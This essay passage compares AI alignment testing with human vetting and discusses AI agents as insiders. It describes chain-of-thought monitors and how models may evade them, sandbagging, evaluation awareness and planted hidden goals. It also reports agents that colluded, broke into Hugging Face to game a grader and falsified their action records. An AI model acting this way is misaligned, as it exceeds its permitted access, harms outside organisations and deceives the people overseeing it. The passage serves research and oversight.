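The AI could also behave differently once review loosens, if it can tell when physicians are checking its work. A thousand approved prescriptions from the first stage would then be weak evidence of how it would behave in the third.

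## What tests of AI alignment can detect

A surgeon builds up a record over years, but a developer must decide whether to release a new AI model before it has much of one. Staff watch how the model behaves in test situations, read the reasoning it writes, and examine its internal workings. These methods roughly correspond to the simulator test, the interview and the polygraph used to vet people. Researchers have also begun to plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it, to measure how often the methods fail.

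### Behavioural audits

In the simplest test, staff put the model in the same scripted situation many times and count how often it misbehaves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company wrote a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the company's products, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

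A model that shows no failures in 100 test runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent by the 3/*n* rule, and that limit applies only to situations like the scripted one. Developers publish their test results in system cards. Six days after OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests its staff had built after training, which matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere.

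An automated audit covers many more situations by having other AI models do most of the work. Anthropic's version runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff write short descriptions of scenarios, such as an agent that finds signs of fraud while doing a company's accounts.
2. An investigator model turns each description into a realistic exchange. It plays the user and invents the files and emails that the tested model sees.
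3. If the tested model behaves well, the investigator can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception and cooperation with misuse.
5. Staff read some of the transcripts themselves, especially those with bad scores.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 by running about 2,300 sessions on 1,150 scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the system card. The model averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. However, an average can hide serious misbehaviour in a small share of sessions. A model would score 1.4 if 40 per cent of its sessions scored 2 and the rest scored 1, but also if 5 per cent scored 9 and the rest scored 1, which would be cause for concern.

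Because AI graders can favour models from their own family, Anthropic also told Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checked whether they scored it higher. *Section 4b*, another summary of the same card, reports an effect of less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview. That rules out strong favouritism, but related models could still overlook the same kinds of misconduct.

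### Reading a model's reasoning

Most advanced models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another model, reads this reasoning alongside the actions and flags anything suspicious. An agent that deletes a file may be tidying up or destroying evidence, and the reasoning may reveal which. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text can be informative because current models need it as working memory on hard problems, so they can't easily keep all their thinking out of it.

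OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests of how much a monitor can detect from a model's chain of thought. In some, researchers change one detail, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor detects that it affected the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which of several methods the model used, or whether the result has a particular property, such as containing a bug. The researchers score monitors by multiplying the share of true cases they catch by the share of harmless cases they clear. A monitor that gets 90 per cent of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

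*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more revealing. But models can leave important things out of their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

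Models' reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI welcomed the finding that models were bad at controlling what their reasoning showed, because it suggested they might also be bad at hiding things from a monitor. By September, Anthropic had rated one of its own models among the most capable it had tested at controlling its reasoning in this way.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied where these changes come from. They measured how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well the models can control what their reasoning shows. The models solved problems better without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text in the first stage of training (measured by lower perplexity). Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement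 learning and training on text written by other models could both increase control over the reasoning.

Neither measure shows that a model hides anything, and Wang and colleagues call both imperfect, but they still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December, draganover collected further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more silent problem-solving (*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2026). If the link holds, the limits on perplexity that Jakub Pachocki suggested would also restrain this trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, also found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

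Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. OpenAI had already found that penalising a model for revealing plans to cheat teaches it to conceal them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by training a model to keep information about its output in its reasoning. The training uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The method largely restored readable reasoning in models that researchers had deliberately degraded, and helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks.

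Outsiders can do little to check how far a given model has deteriorated. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to publish and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One of their tools is a probe, which looks for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a particular state, such as deception. To build one, researchers:

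1. run the model on many examples of honest and deceptive answers;
2. record the activations each time, as a long list of numbers **h**;
3. find a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* such that the score **w**·**h** + *b* is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones;
4. choose a threshold, and flag any new answer that scores above it.

Nix Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such a probe in 2025 on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on different sets of examples, measured on the accuracy index used for the polygraph, where guessing scores 0.50. The National Research Council considered 0.90 a generous estimate for the polygraph. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

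But the researchers tested the probe on deception they had set up themselves, much as polygraph researchers stage mock crimes, and a model that deceives for reasons of its own may produce a different pattern. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider the probe good enough to be a robust defence. Even if it were equally accurate in real use, a 1 per cent false positive rate would mean that false alarms far outnumbered real cases when deception is rare.

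Unlike polygraph examiners, researchers using a probe can strengthen or suppress the pattern they have found, run the model again and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, they have evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer combines these methods. The two are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse. Anthropic released it in September 2026 and ran most of the tests itself.

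| Evidence | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | Slightly more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, but less than Claude Mythos 5 |
| Monitoring of use inside the company | The model worked around safety controls in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses, to finish a user's task; no sandbagging or long-term deception |
| Testing by outside partners | One incident in which the model read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated as low severity |
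| Honesty tests | More willing than recent Claude models to assert falsehoods that it judged fairly harmless, when its instructions asked for them |
| Tests of its ability to evade oversight | Among the most capable models tested, which Anthropic calls weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor |

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low", having previously called it "very low". It attributed the change to incidents recently discovered in cybersecurity evaluations, although the audit scores had improved since Mythos 5. An employer might likewise lose some confidence in its interviews after a bad hire, even if the next candidate interviews well.

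Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument behind such ratings in a form close to a safety case. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and is unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, the way Anthropic trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Each sub-claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

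Several moderate reasons for confidence in a model can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail together. If each of the four had an independent 1 in 5 chance of failing when a model was badly misaligned, all four would fail in 1 of 625 such cases. But Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models rests partly on the same kinds of test, so a blind spot in those tests would weaken at least two of the four reasons. One possible blind spot, which the *Risk Report* lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

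Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still "low", but complained that once the data are in, the company's risk ratings rest on "vibes", even if Mowshowitz thought the resulting decisions were mostly good. The same complaint could be made about a certifying official's "overall common sense judgment" of a missile officer, but the official can at least compare the officer with many others who have done the job.

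### A good score and a later failure

A model can do well on an audit and badly in a particular setting, as Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. AISI then gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

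That is about a fifth of the runs. The June verdict could still be correct, because it described an average over many kinds of situation, whereas the exercise tested only one, without safeguards that ordinary users would have had. If only 1 in 50 audit scenarios led to such behaviour, and then only a fifth of the time, the model would misbehave in 0.4 per cent of sessions. A customer planning to use the model for that kind of work would need the figure for that scenario.

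Finding failures afterwards is also difficult. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and one of those contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. No vetting system for people could re-examine past conduct on that scale, but the result still depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

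### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can check alignment auditors much as nuclear plants check their drug-testing laboratories, by giving them a sample whose contents are already known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the software that scored its answers in training. The model had learned that the software gave recipes higher scores when they included chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. When asked about the goal, the model did not reveal it.

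Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, whereas the team that failed could only converse with it. This is good evidence that access matters, which bears on what Illinois auditors should be able to see. The result is only weak evidence about how often auditors succeed, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 per cent.

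Automated auditors allow many more attempts. Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI investigator, which identified the hidden goal in 13 per cent of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 75 per cent of the time, but someone must still pick out the right answer.

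*AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalties and excessive deference to users. Interpretability tools that worked well alone often failed to help an AI investigator that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret their output. The way researchers planted the behaviour also affected how hard the models were to audit, and models that were also trained not to confess were harder.

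Auditors have found sandbagging harder still to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that relied on behaviour alone failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training a suspect model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. According to Transformer, OpenAI admitted in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

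These detection rates are alignment testing's closest equivalent to the polygraph's table of hits and false alarms. Most of them measure only hits, because auditors who know that a model is flawed have no chance to raise a false alarm about a sound one. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident in training. Researchers do not yet know which, because they have few confirmed examples of accidental flaws.

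### Evaluation awareness

A missile officer always knows that a certification interview is a test, but an AI model has to infer when it is being tested. Researchers use several methods to measure how well models can do this.

One way to find out whether models can recognize a test is to ask them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On the same accuracy index as before, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. Another way is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but this misses suspicions that the model does not write down. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of awareness in the model's activations. An investigator model with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more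 means that awareness of a test seems to have influenced at least one of the tested model's choices.

| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts with internal signs that the model suspected a test | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Transcripts scoring 6 or more | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Transcripts scoring 6 or more | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Transcripts scoring 6 or more | 36% |
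| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts scoring 6 or more | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Samples with evaluation awareness, at high reasoning effort | 41.1% |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its system card. The other Claude figures come from cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Forkast reported the last figure, which comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Only the four figures for scores of 6 or more are directly comparable, and the newest model has the highest of these.

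Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, as Claude should under Anthropic's published principles. In the post, cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Readers told that awareness influenced 43 per cent of transcripts therefore cannot tell how much to adjust the audit's results.

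The size of the adjustment depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of situations that it does not recognise as tests, and never in those that it does. If it recognised a random 43 per cent of tests, auditors would find misbehaviour in 2.85 per cent of sessions, a little over half the true rate, which would be tolerable. But the most dangerous scenarios tend to be the least realistic, and Mythos Preview showed clear signs of awareness that it was being tested mainly in extreme cases, such as when it was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it. If the hypothetical model recognised 95 per cent of such tests, auditors would find misbehaviour in only 0.25 per cent of them, a twentieth of the true rate.

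Researchers can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal patterns linked to that awareness and repeating the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that misaligned behaviour sometimes increased. Anthropic reported that the internal patterns of the later Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. According to Transformer, Apollo said that GPT-6 Astra's awareness was so high that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way.

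### Whether good behaviour carries over

Even a model that never recognised a test would face situations in deployment that no test had covered. How well it behaves in them depends on whether alignment training taught it something general.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that training on one kind of situation sometimes improves a model's behaviour in another. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' misconduct then fell to about zero on a separate test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases much like the test, its score on that test improved, but its behaviour in other audits did not.

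The second result shows the risk of relying on a single test. Two models could get the same excellent score, one because it had learned a principle and the other because it had practised the questions, and the score alone could not distinguish them. Similarly, a reactor operator who has memorised one simulator exercise may look as good as one who understands the plant.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was less optimistic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalise much better than others. But Lindsey's account is later and suggests that the better methods have not solved the problem.

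Bad behaviour can also carry over from one task to unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. A developer who retrains a model for one narrow task therefore has reason to repeat the whole audit, including the parts unrelated to that task.

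### Alignment tests and human vetting

Unlike anyone who vets people, alignment testers can repeat a trial exactly, rewind it and inspect the model's activations behind each choice. A certifying official can interview an officer again, but the officer will remember the first interview. Testers can also plant a flaw in a model to see whether their methods detect it, whereas no agency could ethically turn loyal employees into spies to test its investigators.

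Researchers who test AI models have less background knowledge than psychologists to help them interpret the results. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Psychologists do not fully understand people either, but they know from long experience that traits such as conscientiousness are fairly stable across years and settings. Researchers have no established list of traits for AI models, and the problems with generalisation suggest that a model's honesty in one setting may be weak evidence of its honesty in another.

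Alignment testers also lack a base rate, because nobody knows what share of frontier models have a serious hidden flaw. The nuclear services know what share of their personnel they decertified in past years, which gives a new commander some idea of what to expect. Only a few dozen frontier models exist, and many are closely related, so even a complete record of their flaws would support only a rough estimate.

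Employers can also check an entry test against employees' later conduct, as they have with integrity tests. AI developers could try the same by comparing audit scores with incidents in use, but they have little time to do so before they replace a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. On 23 October, it published its full assessment of what Mythos 5 had done in AISI's exercise. Mythos 5.1 had already replaced that model, and Mythos 5.2 followed less than three weeks later.

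## AI models with insider access

US defence and intelligence agencies have begun to run AI models on networks that people need a security clearance to use, so the limits of alignment tests already matter to them. Researchers have proposed adapting staff vetting to these models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and records of the attack help show which of the proposed checks might work.

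### AI on military networks

In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. It had 1.3 million users by May 2026, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 1.7 million by the start of September, in a workforce of about 3 million. The Department of War says that staff deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the platform's first six months.

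Most of this use does not involve classified information. The platform's first model, a version of Google's Gemini, has approval for Impact Level 5, which includes sensitive but unclassified information, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. On 1 May, the department announced separate agreements covering classified networks with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Pistillo and colleagues report that models now run at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified work, and that defence and intelligence agencies use AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

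Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models may pose a greater insider risk than staff, because most US insider-risk rules cover only people, and detection programmes already exist for staff. The gap may be smaller in practice, because agencies must monitor user activity on classified networks and could detect an AI agent's activity too. But rules written for personnel do not specify when an agent should lose its access.

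### Two proposals

In April 2025, Martin and Mercer proposed sorting measures against AI insiders into the three groups already used in personnel security. The first group, measures before trust, corresponds to entry screening, and the second, measures during trust, corresponds to continuous evaluation. The third, foundations, is the governance and culture that support the other two.

Before granting a model access, an organisation could read its model card, a document describing the model's purpose and test results, much as it would read a CV. It could also test the model's honesty and moral judgement. Once the model has access, software could look for unusual behaviour, and models from different vendors could check each other's work as colleagues do, although different models often make the same mistakes. Martin and Mercer also warn of privilege creep, in which employees who change roles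 keep their old access rights. An AI agent could accumulate access in the same way, or persuade a manager that it needs more.

In June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues published a narrower and more demanding proposal through Apollo Research. Agencies would test each model adversarially, under the conditions in which they intend to use it, to see whether it would misuse its access. They would then monitor it continuously, block harmful actions promptly, and add controls to contain a model that got past both the tests and the monitors. They would also define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model, and how to revoke its access and review the case.

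The memo does not list the disqualifying behaviours, and choosing them would be difficult. The Decoder reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. If one incident disqualified every model from the same developer, agencies might have no frontier models left to use. But agencies would learn that a model was unsuitable only after it had done serious harm if nothing less counted.

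### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

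OpenAI said the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they also gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The agents apparently carried out the attack to get a passing score. Many had an impossible task and wrongly believed that an automatic grader would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on an attempt to find the solutions. Either way, this was large-scale reward hacking. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it seemed useful to the group and because they tended to help their "peers".

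The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. An agency that screened a model only on tasks it could complete might have seen little of this behaviour, which supports the case for testing models under realistic conditions, including ones in which they fail.

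OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
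| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the test and connect its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board. Colleagues also noticed warning signs about Ames, Hanssen and Montes, but these did not lead to timely action either.

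OpenAI also says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from those products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, an agency should vet a model together with the instructions and monitors it will run with. The agency should also find out where monitoring is absent. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work, but the attack came from research tests.

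### Investigations and the California lawsuit

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The outside investigation had serious limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which restricted them to seven questions and mostly to one week of events. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. The researchers could not run the main model themselves. They had too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A judge with a comparable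 connection to a case would probably have to step aside.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. The state is asking the court to make OpenAI change those practices and surrender any resulting profits, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not ruled on the allegations.

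### Human checks and their AI counterparts

Martin and Mercer note that biologists learned long ago to be wary of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to other species, but add that the right kind can still suggest useful hypotheses. When adapting background checks to AI models, it is safer to ask what each check is for and whether another check could serve that purpose than to look for something in a model that resembles a debt or a friendship.

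| Check on a person | Purpose | Possible counterpart for an AI model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Confirm who the person is | A digital fingerprint of the model file, with a record of its instructions and permissions | Good, if the agency holds the file |
| Criminal record | Find past misconduct | A shared register of incidents | Possible, but current records are incomplete |
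| Debts | Find exposure to bribery or pressure | Tests of how easily outsiders can manipulate the model | Fairly good |
| Associates | Find hostile influence | Checks on training data and on contact with other agents | Partial |
| Psychological assessment | Find traits linked to harm | Tests of propensities | Weak so far |
| Colleagues' reports | Notice worrying changes | Monitoring by people and by other models | Partial |
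| Deterrence | Discourage wrongdoing | Warnings to outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model | None established for the model itself |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can identify a model more reliably than a passport identifies a person. However, it does not show who trained the model. An agency that uses a model on the developer's servers must also take the developer's word for which version is running.

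Martin and Mercer suggest that the nearest equivalents of an applicant's debts and suspicious associates are a model's training data or the values its developer instils. For debts, testing whether the model can be manipulated seems closer to the purpose of the check. A model has no need for money, but an attacker may be able to redirect it with false instructions. Testers can try this thousands of times, whereas no agency could offer every applicant a series of realistic bribes. Martin and Mercer also report that models trained to follow instructions tend to be easier to manipulate, so making a model more useful in this way may also make it more vulnerable.

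The July attack suggests that, when vetting a model's associates, its current contacts matter as well as its training data. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. These agents had already found the board, often while looking for ways to cheat, so the figure does not isolate the effect of contact. But agents in Vaid's experiments copied each other's cheating, which also suggests that contact matters. An agency could limit which agents a model can reach, a structural safeguard that would be hard to impose on an employee's friendships.

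The attack is also discouraging for any scheme that relies on agents to report each other, since most of the agents on the board helped with it instead. People who work with an agent may be better placed to notice a problem, as OpenAI's internal team did in May, but they need a way to report it to someone with the authority to stop it.

Psychological assessment is currently the least useful approach. In people, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider activity. Martin and Mercer call the research on AI personality patchy, but think researchers might eventually find statistical links between a model's characteristics and its later misconduct.

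Martin and Mercer apply deterrence to hostile outsiders, who may give up on planting an AI insider if they expect to fail and be exposed. It is less clear that a model can be deterred. The agents in July expected the grader to disqualify them for cheating, and many tried to hide it. Wijk and colleagues examined a sample of agents' records and found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic grader, not people. Other agents may not have cheated because they expected to be caught, but they would be less likely to appear in a sample drawn from the message board.

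### A record of misconduct

Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK's AISI could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training produced the motives behind them. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations.

A register would be of little use if developers could choose what to report, because they have much the same reason to keep quiet as the Texas hospital that let Christopher Duntsch resign. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but made only 27 of them public. If that is right, a register based on public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the cases.

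The register would also need to show how much each model had been used. Suppose one model has five recorded incidents in 10 million tasks and another has one in 10,000. The second has fewer recorded incidents, but its incident rate is 200 times as high. Even rates can mislead, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks. The entry should therefore state how the developer searched, which safeguards were on, and what the model had been asked to do.

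Deciding which models an incident counts against is harder. A criminal record belongs to one person, but developers often build several models from the same base. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model regained control of parts of the company's systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI says the two had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. An agency considering Astra should know about the incident but not automatically count it against Astra. A register could list how models are related and let the assessor decide how much that matters, as an adjudicator weighs the "whole person".

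### Where a model comes from

Martin and Mercer compare a model's origin to a job applicant's nationality. Origin is central to a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The report, by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recommends barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as users of the models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the companies used them for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

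The best argument for considering a model's origin is that tests may miss a planted flaw. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave differently after a certain date, and later alignment training did not reliably remove the deceptive behavior. An assessor who cannot rule out such a flaw has reason to ask who could have planted one and whether they had a motive. The chairs argue that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing.

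A model's country of origin is a crude guide to its behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company. An agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers, examine its internal workings and retrain it, which customers usually cannot do with the leading American models. Under the clearance guidelines, other facts may ease concern about a foreign connection, whereas a ban on all Chinese models applies regardless of such facts.

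The chairs also warn that American companies could become dependent on cheap Chinese models, and that attackers can remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. These may be good reasons for government action, but they are not evidence of how a model would behave with insider access.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Inspectors can find a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because a developer can download it, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. The buyer may never learn where it came from unless each supplier has to record which model it started with.

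The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about the supplier's terms, not its nationality. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department blacklisted Anthropic, which was not among the eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May. According to press reports cited by Pistillo and colleagues, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos in April despite the blacklist. A military customer has reason to care whether a supplier will restrict its work, but that is a separate question from whether the model would leak a file or sabotage a system.

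### Whether the risks are "functionally indistinguishable"

Pistillo and colleagues claim that AI models with privileged access pose an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of people. The claim is convincing with regard to damage, since a leaked secret does the same harm whoever leaks it. The July agents were also insiders at OpenAI, which had given them access to the internal service they misused, although they were intruders at Hugging Face.

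The claim is much weaker when applied to causes. Human insiders may act out of greed, grievance or conviction, and background checks look for signs of these. OpenAI traced the agents' conduct partly to training, in which cheating and unauthorised probing had sometimes earned rewards and become more common. A review of the training records might have found this cause, but a check on debts or loyalties would not have.

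Scale and remedies also differ. About 700 agents running on two models took part, whereas a human conspirator has to recruit each accomplice separately. But investigators could read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and OpenAI could shut down every copy of the main model within days. No security service has comparable evidence about a spy ring or comparable control over one. An open-weight model can't be controlled that way either once other people have downloaded it.

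Pistillo and colleagues caution that misbehaviour in contrived tests does not necessarily mean that a model will misbehave in use. Much of their evidence of blackmail, sabotage and deception comes from such tests. The July attack is stronger evidence because it began in a test that nobody had designed to provoke an attack on a real company. It still took place under unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, very long runs and some safeguards switched off. An agent on a classified network should have more safeguards, but it too will sometimes receive a task it cannot complete, and the person who assigned it may not know that.

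## Whether AI should meet a stricter standard than people

An agency that gives an AI agent access to a classified network could hold the agent to the same standard as a human analyst or to a stricter one. Philosophers have debated a version of this choice since 2019, mainly whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions better than people do. Road safety officials face the choice in practice, because self-driving cars now have a long enough record to compare with human drivers.

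### The double-standard debate

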